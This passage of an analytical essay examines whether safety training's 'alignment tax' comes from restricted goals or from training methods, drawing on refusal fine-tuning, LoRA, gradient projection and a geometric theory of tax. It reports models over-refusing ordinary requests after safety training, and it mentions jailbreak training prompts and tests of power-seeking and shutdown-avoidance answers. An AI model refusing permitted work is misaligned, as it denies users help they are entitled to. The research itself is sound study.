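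The paper also makes the stronger claim that if the model's input doesn't include what the user intends and has authorized, training on inputs and outputs can teach it only "a surface correlate" of safe action. That is plausible when two identical requests come from people with different permissions, because nothing in the input distinguishes them. The claim applies less to a rule such as the ban on a second factory, which developers can write into the input. A broader idea is that safety training changes a model's outputs without fully changing what produces them. Ulurmak and Kurban treat this as a hypothesis about particular models, not a settled explanation.

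### When goal and method interact

The identity assigns each lost unit to one of its four terms, but this doesn't always reveal how much of a gap the goal caused and how much the method caused. Suppose the laboratory trains four models, using two methods for each goal:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted goal | 18 | 20 |
| Restricted goal | 7 | 5 |

Method B is 2 units better than method A for the unrestricted goal and 2 units worse for the restricted one, so the gap is 11 with method A and 15 with method B.

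The unrestricted model from method A produces 18 units and the restricted model from method B produces 5, a difference of 13. If we change the goal first, the goal accounts for a loss of 11 units and the method for a loss of 2. If we change the method first, output rises by 2 units, and the goal then accounts for a loss of 15. Both calculations are correct, and the table gives no reason to prefer either.

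Lewontin (2006) made this argument about genes and environments in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, a reprint of a 1974 paper. If two men each lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks. But if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. The analysis of variance, a standard statistical method, is meant to avoid this problem by dividing the differences among individuals into a genetic part, an environmental part and a remainder for interaction. Lewontin calls the underlying equation "completely tautological", since its terms balance by definition.

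The four-part identity is also a tautology. It measures training cost relative to the best agent with the same goal, so if the skill deficit is zero, the restricted model's training cost is 3 under method A and 5 under method B. Under the identity, the extra 2 units are training cost, but one could equally well attribute them to the goal, because it is hard to train with method B.

For the same reason, averaging over published studies doesn't isolate the effect of the goal. If half of all laboratories used method A and half used the other, the average gap would be 13. If nine in ten used method A, it would be 11.4, although no model had changed. Lewontin makes the same point about populations, where the apparent importance of genes depends on which environments are common. *Diversity and its causes*, a later discussion of Lewontin's work, describes the problem of choosing the weights. They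 could be equal, follow the researcher's interests or reflect history.

In one case, the order of the changes would not matter. If method B added 2 units under either goal, the restricted model would make 9 instead of 5, and the gap would be 11 with both methods. Lewontin warns against assuming that effects add up this way just because they seem to within a narrow range of conditions. When biologists raised fruit-fly larvae of various genetic types at three temperatures, the types that survived best at one temperature often did not survive best at another.

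Interactions also occur in AI training. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measured harmful behavior rather than test scores, and found that safety training reduced this behavior in some training environments and increased it in others, depending on their design. In one environment, two base models learned harmful exploits, while chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behavior. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only behavior a model already produces, and safety training had made the harmful behavior rare.

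It is sometimes unclear whether two training methods teach the same goal. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compared training a model to disagree with descriptions of bad character traits with training it to agree with descriptions of good ones. Attacks succeeded about equally often against the two versions, but the one trained to disagree with bad traits did better on standard tests of ability. That difference in scores is a training cost if we describe the methods as two ways of teaching the same goal, but a cost of the goal if we describe them as teaching two slightly different goals.

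### Costs that persist across good methods

A critic can fairly object that this makes the strong thesis too easy to defend. If capable researchers try many different methods and some performance loss always remains, a real handicap becomes more likely, even though no experiment covers every possible agent. The 2025 survey on trustworthy reasoning reports something similar: the methods it reviewed reduced the performance loss, but a slight drop remained.

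Scientists often reason this way. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* describes how the botanist Robert Brown noticed pollen grains jiggling in water in 1827. Brown first suspected that the pollen of that plant was responsible, but the pollen of other plants moved too, and so did powdered minerals. Each trial ruled out a rival explanation, and physicists eventually took the motion as evidence of molecules. Early electron micrographs of bacteria also showed bag-shaped structures, called mesosomes, but these appeared only with certain ways of preparing the sample, and scientists concluded that the preparation had created them.

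The objection is right that persistent costs are evidence. Bayes' rule tells us how much they count for. Suppose researchers have subtracted the output cost, which both sides expect, and still find a shortfall. Suppose also that they would find one 95 percent of the time if the goal really handicapped agents, with baseline slack hiding it in the other cases, and 80 percent of the time if it didn't, because of clumsy training. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which the finding should multiply the odds of a real handicap, is

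0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2.

These figures are only illustrative. With them, someone who gave the handicap a 10 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 12 percent. If better methods cut the 80 percent to 20, the ratio becomes

0.95 / 0.20 = 4.75,

and the same person should go from 10 percent to about 35. A shortfall is strong evidence only if it would probably have been absent without a handicap.

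Ten clumsy experiments could together match a good one, since 0.95/0.80 raised to the tenth power is about 5.6. But this requires the experiments to be independent, given whether the handicap is real. If all ten involve fine-tuning a finished model in the same way, the later ones mostly repeat the first. Schupbach notes that even experiments scientists regard as diverse often share sources of error, and argues that their diversity should depend on which rival explanations they can rule out. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, examines the limits of this account for agreement among theoretical models rather than among experiments. The survey defines its tax in terms of fine-tuning, so the slight drop that remains could be a side effect of fine-tuning, much as mesosomes were a side effect of preparing the sample.

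On the same illustrative figures, finding no shortfall is stronger evidence than finding one. With clumsy methods, a study would find no shortfall 5 percent of the time if there were a real handicap and 20 percent of the time if there were none, a likelihood ratio of 4 to 1 against the handicap. With good methods, the figures are 5 and 80 percent, a ratio of 16 to 1.

A defender of the strong thesis can still misuse this reply by blaming the training every time a cost appears. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Popper separated legitimate excuses from evasive ones. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, but they also calculated its position, and in 1846 they found Neptune. Blaming the training is legitimate if it comes with a similarly testable prediction, such as that a particular change of method will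 shrink the cost while the goal and the compute stay the same.

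## How the same safety data costs more or less under different training

Researchers have tested a prediction close to this one. They trained the same models on the same refusals in two ways, once letting training adjust every weight and once limiting it to a very small change. If the goal caused most of the alignment tax, both versions should have lost about the same amount of ability. In most of these tests, the version with the small change lost far less.

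### How fine-tuning damages other skills

A language model uses one large set of numbers, its weights, for everything it does, including solving equations, writing code and answering questions about chemistry. At each step of fine-tuning, a program measures the model's error on a few examples and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce that error. If every example pairs a harmful question with a refusal, the program never measures the model's error in algebra, so nothing prevents the adjustments from making its algebra worse. Machine-learning researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

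In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun and colleagues put the idea into a formula. Let g be the gradient of the error on some existing skill, which is a list of how fast that error rises as each weight increases. Let s be the same list for the safety error. A training step changes the weights by −ηs, where η is a small number, and the skill's error then changes by about

−η(g · s),

where g · s is the sum of the products of matching entries. A positive g · s means that the step improves both, and a negative one means that it makes the skill worse.

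Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (1, 2) and s = (3, −2). Then g · s = 3 − 4 = −1. With η = 0.1, one step reduces the safety error by about 1.3 but raises the skill's error by about 0.1. The safety goal doesn't require this damage. Subtracting the part of s that lies along g leaves (3.2, −1.6), and g · (3.2, −1.6) = 0. To a first approximation, a step in this corrected direction leaves the skill's error unchanged and still reduces the safety error by 1.28.

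Fine-tuning can also change a model in more ways than the task needs. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) compared a 14-billion-weight model before and after full fine-tuning on refusals. In most layers, the change had a stable rank of about 40 to 100, which is roughly the number of independent directions it covered. Earlier studies had found that one or a few directions largely govern whether a model refuses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman conjecture that the other directions are unnecessary for safety and interfere with the weights that reasoning depends on.

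Short refusals can do a third kind of damage in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In the DirectRefusal dataset, the whole chain of thought for every harmful question is "I should not answer this question!" Five passes through 1,000 such examples repeat that sentence 5,000 times and include no question that deserves longer thought. An easy way to fit the data is to make the sentence more likely after any question, harmful or not.

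Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that their fully fine-tuned models often refused ordinary programming tasks. The standard testing software starts each of the model's answers with a line announcing a Python script, which in effect forces it to write code. The researchers suspect that this line explains why such a model got an unusually high programming score in an earlier study, and they removed it from their own tests. If they are right, the model could still program, but its habit of refusing hid that ability when the line was absent.

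*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares models trained on bare refusals, on the reasons for refusing without the refusal itself, and on both. Across four model families, those trained on reasons alone answered many more harmless questions that sound dangerous, and they still rarely complied with harmful ones. Prompting the other models to think step by step didn't close the gap, so the answers used in training appear to matter.

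### The *Safety Tax* experiment

In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how much refusal training can reduce a model's reasoning ability. Their main model was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned all its weights for five passes over 1,000 harmful questions with refusals. They trained one version on DirectRefusal, a dataset they had built for the purpose, and another on SafeChain, a dataset in which each answer follows long reasoning about the particular request.

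The team then tested the models on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They also asked each model 1,000 harmful questions and used a moderation model to count the harmful answers.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7% |
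| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| s1.1-32B with direct refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| s1.1-32B with reasoned refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8% |

Training on the direct refusals lowered the model's scores by 30.9 points on average, more than reasoning training had raised them. This training took about ten minutes on eight processors.

The reasoned refusals lowered the model's score by only 7.1 points, but they also left it much less safe than the direct refusals did. We therefore can't tell whether the model kept more of its ability because of the longer reasoning or because it had learned less about refusing. The safety test also favored the direct refusals, whose training questions came from the same collection, BeaverTails, as the test questions.

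In two other reasoning models, the loss of ability didn't closely track the gain in safety. With reasoned refusals, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B lost only 1 point on GPQA, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 percent. LIMO-32B lost 8 points on GPQA while its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 percent. That result would be odd if the restricted goal itself caused the loss of ability.

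Huang and colleagues conclude that "there seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between reasoning and safety, but in the same passage they tie it to the sequential pipeline they studied, in which developers teach reasoning first and safety second. They used only supervised fine-tuning and say the results may not carry over to reinforcement learning. These limits weaken the support that the trade-off seems to give to the view that restricted goals handicap agents.

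The first two rows of the table give another reason to suspect the pipeline. Training the chat model to reason raised its rate of harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent. It is more natural to explain this as the later training damaging an ability it didn't exercise than to conclude that an agent with the goal of solving mathematics problems must be bad at refusing dangerous requests. The same explanation works just as well when the safety training comes second.

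### Low-rank updates on the same refusals

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, limits how much fine-tuning can change. It freezes a layer's original table of weights, W, and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Here r is the rank, and α is a fixed scaling factor. For a table of 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 1 adjusts 8,000.

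At rank 1, A is a single row and B is a single column. When the layer receives an input x, the addition contributes αB(Ax), where Ax is one number that measures how far x points in the direction A. If training finds a direction that distinguishes harmful requests, Ax is large when someone asks how to build a bomb, and the addition pushes the layer's output toward a refusal. For a geometry problem, Ax is close to zero, so the layer's output is almost unchanged. Training might not find such a clean direction, but it can't spread the change in each table of weights over dozens of directions.

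Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried this on three reasoning models that Huang and colleagues had not used, with 7, 8 and 14 billion weights. They trained each one on DirectRefusal, once with full fine-tuning and once with rank-1 LoRA, at the same learning rate. They measured safety on BeaverTails and on 310 forbidden requests from StrongREJECT. They measured reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two programming tests, averaging over eight attempts at each question.

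The paper plots its scores without listing them, but the pattern is consistent. Full fine-tuning made the models much safer and substantially worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe and left their reasoning close to the original level, and the 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning improved slightly. Ranks of 1, 4 and 8 performed similarly, but rank 64, which gives LoRA more freedom, noticeably lowered the GPQA score and made the model less safe.

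The LoRA models trained on the data ten times and the fully fine-tuned models five times, so the two methods differed in the amount of training as well as in the kind of change they allowed. That difference in training probably doesn't explain the result, since the LoRA models kept their skills despite seeing the refusals more often. Small losses remained for the 14-billion-parameter model on the programming tests and the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tried to remove them by reducing the overlap between the update and the original weights, but the gains were modest and inconsistent.

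A bigger limitation is that LoRA didn't work for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model without special reasoning training. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think this is because LoRA best protects abilities that draw on many independent directions. They believe reasoning is such an ability and following instructions is not.

*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (Mou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) complicates that explanation because it reports good results from LoRA on larger instruction-tuned models. The researchers trained on 4,000 jailbreak prompts, which are attempts to trick a model into complying, each paired with a safe response. Their tests of ability included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects.

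| Model | Training | Successful jailbreaks | MMLU | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.05% | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 67.2 | 60.4 |
| | LoRA | 7.80% | 69.5 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 18.30% | 54.5 | 45.8 |
| | Full fine-tuning | 0.05% | 9.3 | 32.6 |
| | LoRA | 0.45% | 53.5 | 45.6 |

Llama scored 9.3 on MMLU, where random guessing would score about 25 because each question has four options. Lost knowledge alone wouldn't explain a score that far below chance, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers. When Mou and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models often refused harmless requests.

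In the Qwen comparison, the LoRA version is also less safe, but a third version makes it less likely that LoRA preserved mathematical ability by learning less about refusing. Mou and colleagues fully fine-tuned Qwen on the same 4,000 safety examples mixed with 12,000 general ones, a common way to limit forgetting. Jailbreaks succeeded against this version 16.25 percent of the time, and it scored 61.4 on MATH-500. The LoRA version did better than this one on all three safety tests and all four ability tests, so it wasn't simply trading safety for ability.

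Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, say that LoRA is consistently less safe than full fine-tuning. They cite Xue and Mirzasoleiman for this, although that paper reports comparable safety. They argue that models mix the directions for refusing with unrelated concepts, so LoRA may end up with poor directions when it starts from random numbers. They therefore chose its starting directions with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into more interpretable features. Their version of Gemma-2-9B reached a safety rate of 99.6 percent, 7.4 points above full fine-tuning, though they changed only 0.19 percent of its weights. This suggests that a small change can be enough to teach refusals, even if plain LoRA sometimes falls short.

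A small change to a model can still harm its other skills. When Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a different set of safety data, its score for following precise instructions fell from 64.3 to 57.3 with full fine-tuning and to 51.4 with LoRA. On MMLU the two methods differed by only half a point. LoRA limits how many directions an update can use, but the update can still use a direction that another skill depends on.

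### Steering updates away from existing skills

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* deals with this directly through gradient projection. The method estimates the gradients of a few general skills, typically from 200 examples each, and then removes the part of every safety step that lies along those gradients, as in the example with two weights. It recalculates the gradients at regular intervals because they shift as the model changes.

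With this correction, Qwen's instruction-following score fell to 63.0 instead of 57.3. Its score on SimpleQA, a hard test of factual knowledge, started at 3.3 and fell to 0.8 under ordinary fine-tuning, but rose to 3.6 with the correction. The correction slightly reduced the safety gain, raising the StrongREJECT score from 44.8 to 87.4, compared with 90.5 under ordinary fine-tuning. But when Sun and colleagues used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the correction raised the StrongREJECT score from 63.6 to 72.6 and more than doubled the SimpleQA score.

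The method protects only the skills that its samples represent, which in these experiments were helpfulness and truthfulness. Qwen's score on AdvGLUE, a test with deliberately misleading wording, fell from 77.6 to 69.5 under ordinary fine-tuning, and the correction recovered only 0.2 points. The correction also lengthened training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes. In Leike's terms, the developer accepts a higher development tax to get a lower performance tax. Mixing in 10,000 general examples instead would have taken 4 hours 5 minutes.

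Projection also works in reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues had not tested. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* records the inputs K that each layer receives while the model processes 1,000 questions on common sense, mathematics and code. It then allows only changes Δ to the layer's weights W for which ΔK is approximately 0. This keeps (W + Δ)K close to WK, so the layer's response to those inputs stays almost the same.

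The researchers compared this with two simpler kinds of reinforcement learning. Unprotected training made the models safe but substantially damaged their general abilities. Adding the usual penalty for drifting from the original model prevented most of that damage, but also much of the safety gain. Projection preserved both safety and general abilities. It moved the weights further than either alternative, yet disturbed the models' internal responses to general questions less than unprotected training did. The damage therefore seems to depend more on the direction of a change than on its size.

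*SAVeR²*, by a different team (Sun and colleagues), combines projection with verifiable rewards. A grading model checks whether the reasoning assesses the danger of the request, whether the whole response is free of harmful content, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the refusal offers useful advice. These four checks replace a single safety score. If a safety step would make the model worse at the reasoning exercises mixed into its training, the method removes the conflicting part. Otherwise it leaves the step unchanged.

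The team tested this on the same 7-billion reasoning model that Xue and Mirzasoleiman had used. The average safety score rose from 44.0 to 92.8, while average ability fell by the 0.7 points mentioned earlier. An existing method called STAR-1, which fine-tunes a model on reasoned refusals, reached only 82.8 for safety and lowered ability by 4 points. Removing the projection from SAVeR² lowered the MATH-500 score from 93.1 to 90.6 and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 33.7 to 32.5. It also made the model slightly less safe, so the projection protected reasoning without reducing safety.

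Averages can hide losses, however. The original model scored 39.8 on LiveCodeBench, 6 points more than the SAVeR² version. SAVeR² also made the model refuse too much, which mathematics scores do not measure. Across three sets of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the original model refused 4.7 percent and the SAVeR² version refused 47.7 percent. Further training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3 percent but made the model somewhat less safe.

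### How much of the tax came from the method

The four-part identity shows what we can learn by changing the method. Suppose two models have the same restricted goal, and we compare both with the same unrestricted model. The output cost, skill deficit and baseline slack are then equal for the two, so they cancel when we subtract one measured gap from the other:

gap with full fine-tuning − gap with LoRA = training cost of full fine-tuning − training cost of LoRA.

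For Llama, the MMLU gap was 45.1 points with full fine-tuning and 1.0 with LoRA. The part of the gap due to training can't be negative with LoRA, so it was at least 44.1 points with full fine-tuning, nearly the whole gap. The same calculation for Qwen on MATH-500 gives at least 9.8 of 10.8 points. Neither calculation requires knowing how well an ideal agent would do.

Both assume that the two methods taught the same goal. This is reasonable for Llama's handling of jailbreaks, because both versions resisted nearly all of them. If the fully fine-tuned version had instead learned a stricter goal, such as refusing almost everything, that goal could explain its low score. But refusing harmful requests still wouldn't explain it, since the LoRA version refused them too and kept its score.

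We can't do this calculation for the 30.9 points that s1.1-32B lost, because Xue and Mirzasoleiman didn't train that model. Judging by their results on three similar models with almost the same data, much of s1.1-32B's loss probably came from the training method too. The small losses that remain with LoRA could be noise, further training cost or a real skill deficit. They are unlikely to be an output cost on a mathematics test, because a rule against answering harmful questions doesn't forbid solving equations.

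These experiments taught models to refuse requests, and none gave a model a goal that forbids gaining too much power. Whether to refuse depends mostly on the current request, but an agent may gain too much power through a long series of actions that each look harmless. For example, leasing one warehouse might be within the limit, while leasing a fifth might exceed it.

A model may need a more complicated change to learn that distinction than to learn to refuse. According to Xue and Mirzasoleiman's theoretical analysis, LoRA can teach a task well only if the task needs no more independent directions than the rank allows. If a limit on power needs many directions, a rank-1 update would fail to teach it, and a larger update might damage other skills. That damage would still come from the training, and a restriction present from the start of training might avoid it. But we can't estimate the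 size of the damage from the small loss of skill caused by teaching refusals.

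## A theory that splits the alignment tax into removable and irremovable parts

Better training methods removed most of the tax in these experiments, but a small part often remained. Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a formula for how much should remain even in the largest models. This is the most direct attempt so far to compute an irreducible alignment tax. A result above zero could easily be mistaken for proof that safe goals handicap an agent. The paper is purely theoretical. Young reinterprets earlier results, such as the success of LoRA, but doesn't count them as evidence because many other theories would fit them too.

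### Safety and ability as directions

For each token it reads, every layer of a language model produces a list of d numbers, called a representation. In a large model, d is several thousand. Young assumes that concepts correspond to directions in this d-dimensional space, so the further a representation points in some direction, the more strongly the concept is present. The theory then needs four ingredients:

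- The safety direction, v, is an arrow of length 1. Moving the representation along it makes the model safer.
- Each capability has its own arrow of length 1, c, which points the way that would raise the model's score fastest. All the directions one can make by combining these arrows form the capability subspace.
- Safety training moves the representation by a shift, δ. The safety gain is v · δ, and the change in a capability is c · δ.
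- The perturbation budget, B, is the greatest length the shift may have. It stands for the penalty that developers often use to keep a fine-tuned model close to the original.

Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of the projection of the safety direction, v, onto the capability subspace. The projection is the part of v that lies within that subspace. With a single capability direction, c, τ is (v · c)², which is 0 if v and c are at right angles and 1 if they lie along the same line.

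Suppose a representation has only two numbers, the budget is 1, the capability direction c is (1, 0) and the safety direction v is (−0.2, 0.98). The overlap is −0.2, so the tax rate is its square, 0.04. A shift along v gives the largest possible safety gain, 1, but lowers the capability by 0.2. A shift of (0, 1) gives a safety gain of 0.98 and leaves the capability unchanged. The developer can avoid the whole capability loss by giving up 2 percent of the safety gain.

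Young's frontier equation covers every such choice. If α is the angle between the two arrows and ΔC is the change in capability, the largest possible safety gain is

ΔS = ΔC cos α + sin α √(B² − ΔC²).

At 90 degrees, the equation becomes ΔS = √(B² − ΔC²), so a developer who keeps capability unchanged can still use the whole budget for safety. At 0 degrees, it becomes ΔS = ΔC, which means safety and capability rise together, although Young calls this an unavoidable trade-off. At 180 degrees, it becomes ΔS = −ΔC, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other.

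The tax rate is the same in both cases because squaring removes the sign. If v were (0.2, 0.98) in the example, a shift along it would raise the capability by 0.2, and the tax rate would still be 0.04. A high rate therefore means that safety and capability are linked, but the link may help or hurt. The rate does determine how much safety a developer can gain without changing any capability, which is B√(1 − τ).

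### The part that shrinks in larger models

A language model represents many more features than it has dimensions, so the arrows can't all be at right angles to one another. Some overlap with the safety direction is only a result of this crowding, and it should shrink as d grows. Young calls the rest intrinsic, meaning that it would remain with unlimited dimensions because the tasks themselves are related. If the unrelated arrows point in random directions, then on average

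τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d.

The irreducible part, τ₀, is the sum of the squared intrinsic overlaps, and m′ is the number of unrelated capabilities. Each unrelated capability adds 1/d on average, because the squares of the d coordinates of an arrow of length 1 add up to 1, so an arrow pointing in a random direction has an average squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction.

Suppose safety has an intrinsic overlap of 0.2 with one capability, which gives an irreducible part of 0.2² = 0.04, and that there are 100 unrelated capabilities:

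| Dimensions (d) | Irreducible part | Crowding part | Tax rate | Safety gain available with no change in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.04 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 96.7% of B |
| 16,384 | 0.04 | 0.006 | 0.046 | 97.7% of B |
| Unlimited | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | 98.0% of B |

Young suggests that persuasive writing may overlap intrinsically with safety, because persuasion and manipulation both require a model of what the reader believes. Advanced chemistry may be similar, because the same knowledge can be used to make medicines and poisons.

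To find out which capabilities are like this, Young proposes plotting the tax on each task against d in a family of models. If the tax keeps falling as d increases, it came from crowding, and larger models will solve the problem. If it levels off above zero, Young concludes that the trade-off is fundamental.

Researchers have to plot each task separately, because the total can also level off when the number of unrelated capabilities grows with d. If that number grew from 100 to 400 as d grew from 4,096 to 16,384, the crowding part would stay at 0.024. Researchers would also need to estimate the tax rate itself from the model's representations. A drop in test scores is a poor substitute, since it also depends on the budget and on how well the training method chose its shift. In the two-number example, a poorly chosen shift would lose 0.2 of the capability at every model size, while a better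 one could avoid any loss.

### Evidence on alignment tax and model size

Early results seemed to favor the optimistic half of this theory. The prompt that Askell and colleagues tried hurt only small models at programming. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic's RLHF made small models worse but improved large ones. The large models improved only when the prompt contained no worked examples; with examples, they did about as well as before. Bai and colleagues warned that safety research on small models alone could mislead people about large ones.

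These results don't confirm that crowding was the cause. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models forget less during fine-tuning, which would also reduce their tax. Crowding doesn't explain the improvements either, because removing an overlap can at most shrink a loss to zero. The large models may have improved because they learned to understand what the questioner wanted, which would explain why they gained nothing when the prompt already contained examples.

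Askell and colleagues also found what looks like a plateau on Lambada, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Their prompt imposed a small tax that didn't depend significantly on model size. But formatting details changed the scores far more than the prompt did, so this is weak evidence that polite conversation and word-guessing fundamentally conflict.

More recent studies have mixed results. In *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. Their method combines reinforcement learning with examples of safe answers, and keeps the model close to its original behavior only on harmless requests. Errors on safety tests fell by 16 to 30 percentage points, and reasoning scores stayed level or rose at every size. The study therefore measured no alignment tax, but the method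 also rewarded useful answers, and that extra training may have hidden one.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned four models on direct refusals. The average reasoning score rose by 1.9 points for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but fell by 4.7 for a DeepSeek model of the same size, so the alignment tax can differ greatly between models of equal size. *The Alignment Veto* similarly found no significant correlation between size and extra refusals across 17 models, but each further stage of training increased those refusals within two model families.

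The tax also varies by task, as Young's theory allows. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training left a 4-billion-parameter model's performance on one task within 5 points of its starting score, but reduced it slightly on another and severely on a third. Because the study tested only one model size, it can't show whether any of these losses would level off as models grow.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) lists earlier findings on the tax and model size, and in none of them does the tax grow with size. Canale's experiment used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights and included questions about seeking power and wealth, avoiding shutdown and accepting correction. Each question offered two answers. Before Canale trained them, the models chose the risky answer 37 to 48 percent of the time. Canale counted how many training examples it took to reduce this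 to 5 percent while keeping the MMLU score within 2 points of the original.

A model ten times larger needed about 30 percent as many examples, but total computation tripled because each example took more computation to process. Most of this reduction in examples occurred among the smaller models, so it may not continue beyond 72 billion weights. The smallest model met its targets in only one of six runs on these questions and a set about truthfulness, because it lost too much general ability during training.

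This comes closer to a power-forbidding goal than the refusal experiments do, but choosing a cautious answer about power is much easier than giving up power during a long task. Canale also measured the effort of training, not the ability lost, so the results neither show a plateau nor rule one out. A proper test would measure the ability lost at a fixed level of safety. Canale recommends using at least five model sizes that span a factor of 100, all trained on the same data with the same recipe.

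### What a plateau would leave open

Even if researchers ran this test and found a clear plateau for some task, the models would still share their pretraining data, which affects how much two directions overlap. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, pretrained 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. Adding toxic text made the concept of toxicity easier to pick out inside the model. Up to a point, it also let the researchers steer the model away from toxic language with less damage to its general abilities.

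In a smaller experiment, Li and colleagues trained tiny networks to fit 12 features into 4 dimensions, and found that features that were rare in the data overlapped more with others. Real crowding is therefore not random, and Young acknowledges that the m′/d rate may not hold in real models. The formal definition ties the irreducible part to the training data, which developers can change, although Young describes it as determined by "the structure of the world". A plateau across models trained on the same data could therefore disappear with different data.

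Another difficulty is that Young represents safety training by a single average shift, although the real shift varies between inputs. Suppose training moves the representation by the full budget of 1 on the 10 percent of requests that are harmful, and not at all on the rest. The average shift is 0.1, so with an overlap of −0.2 the formula predicts a capability loss of 0.02. But if the capability is algebra, and no algebra question is harmful, the model answers every algebra question exactly as before. The average therefore gives the wrong prediction for an algebra benchmark, even though Young considers it suitable for predicting benchmark scores.

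The chemistry example has a similar problem. Young reasons that if safety and a dangerous capability point in the same direction, removing the danger means removing the capability. That is true if safety requires the model not to know the chemistry, but a hired chemist can know how to make nerve gas and refuse to make it. Turning down those orders reduces the chemist's output but not the chemist's skill.

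In practice, the safety direction usually represents refusal. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), for example, creates its unaligned comparison models by removing a single refusal direction from their weights. Young says the theory takes the safety direction as given, and that finer distinctions may need several directions. A limit on an agent's power is probably one of these distinctions.

The theory also describes only small changes to the original model. Young notes that larger shifts may rotate the safety and capability directions. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) studies the reverse problem, in which fine-tuning on harmless tasks damages safety, and proves that under certain conditions this happens even when the fine-tuning and safety directions barely overlap at first. The real tax could therefore be higher or lower than Young's formula predicts.

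Finally, the budget makes sense only when there is an existing model to stay close to. The earlier theory in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) is also about fine-tuning. Young's irreducible tax is what would remain if developers made the model wider but still pretrained it without the restriction and edited it afterwards. An agent that learned its restricted goal from the first step of training would have no unrestricted original, and its representations would develop together with the goal. Young's formula gives no value for that agent's tax, so even a perfect plateau would not show whether the goal handicaps it.

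## Training on a restricted objective from the start

A model trained on a restricted objective from the start has no earlier skills for safety training to damage. If such damage caused the whole alignment tax, a model trained this way should show no tax.

Even if a tax remained, it might not come from the goal. A model given extra safety text is trained on a different mix of text from its unrestricted counterpart, usually in a different order. The restricted objective may also be harder to learn. For example, an agent that has to do well under either of two deadlines must practice two plans, while an agent that can always pick the longer deadline needs only one. All of these losses still count as training cost in the four-part identity.

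It is also unclear what a restricted objective would be for a language model. Pretraining nearly always uses the same objective, predicting the next token. Researchers restrict it indirectly, by changing or labeling the training text. Only the small game-playing agents described later in this section have a restriction built into their reward.

### Labels and rewritten web pages

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tried several ways of using human judgments during pretraining, and conditional training worked best. In this method, a reward model scores the training text for problems such as insults, leaked personal details and buggy code, and the language model learns to predict text given its score. People can then ask the model for high-scoring text.

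This reduced undesirable text by up to a factor of ten, and the models did about as well on other tasks as models with ordinary pretraining. They also satisfied human preferences much better than models that learned undesirable behavior first and unlearned it in fine-tuning. A later thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), compares five such methods. Conditional training usually performed best on both safety and ability, though filtering out the undesirable text gave better results on a programming test.

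Conditional training may have reduced performance so little because it discards no training text. The model still trains on low-scoring text and learns whatever facts it contains. It also learns what such text looks like and could presumably write some on request, so it is doubtful that the model has a restricted goal.

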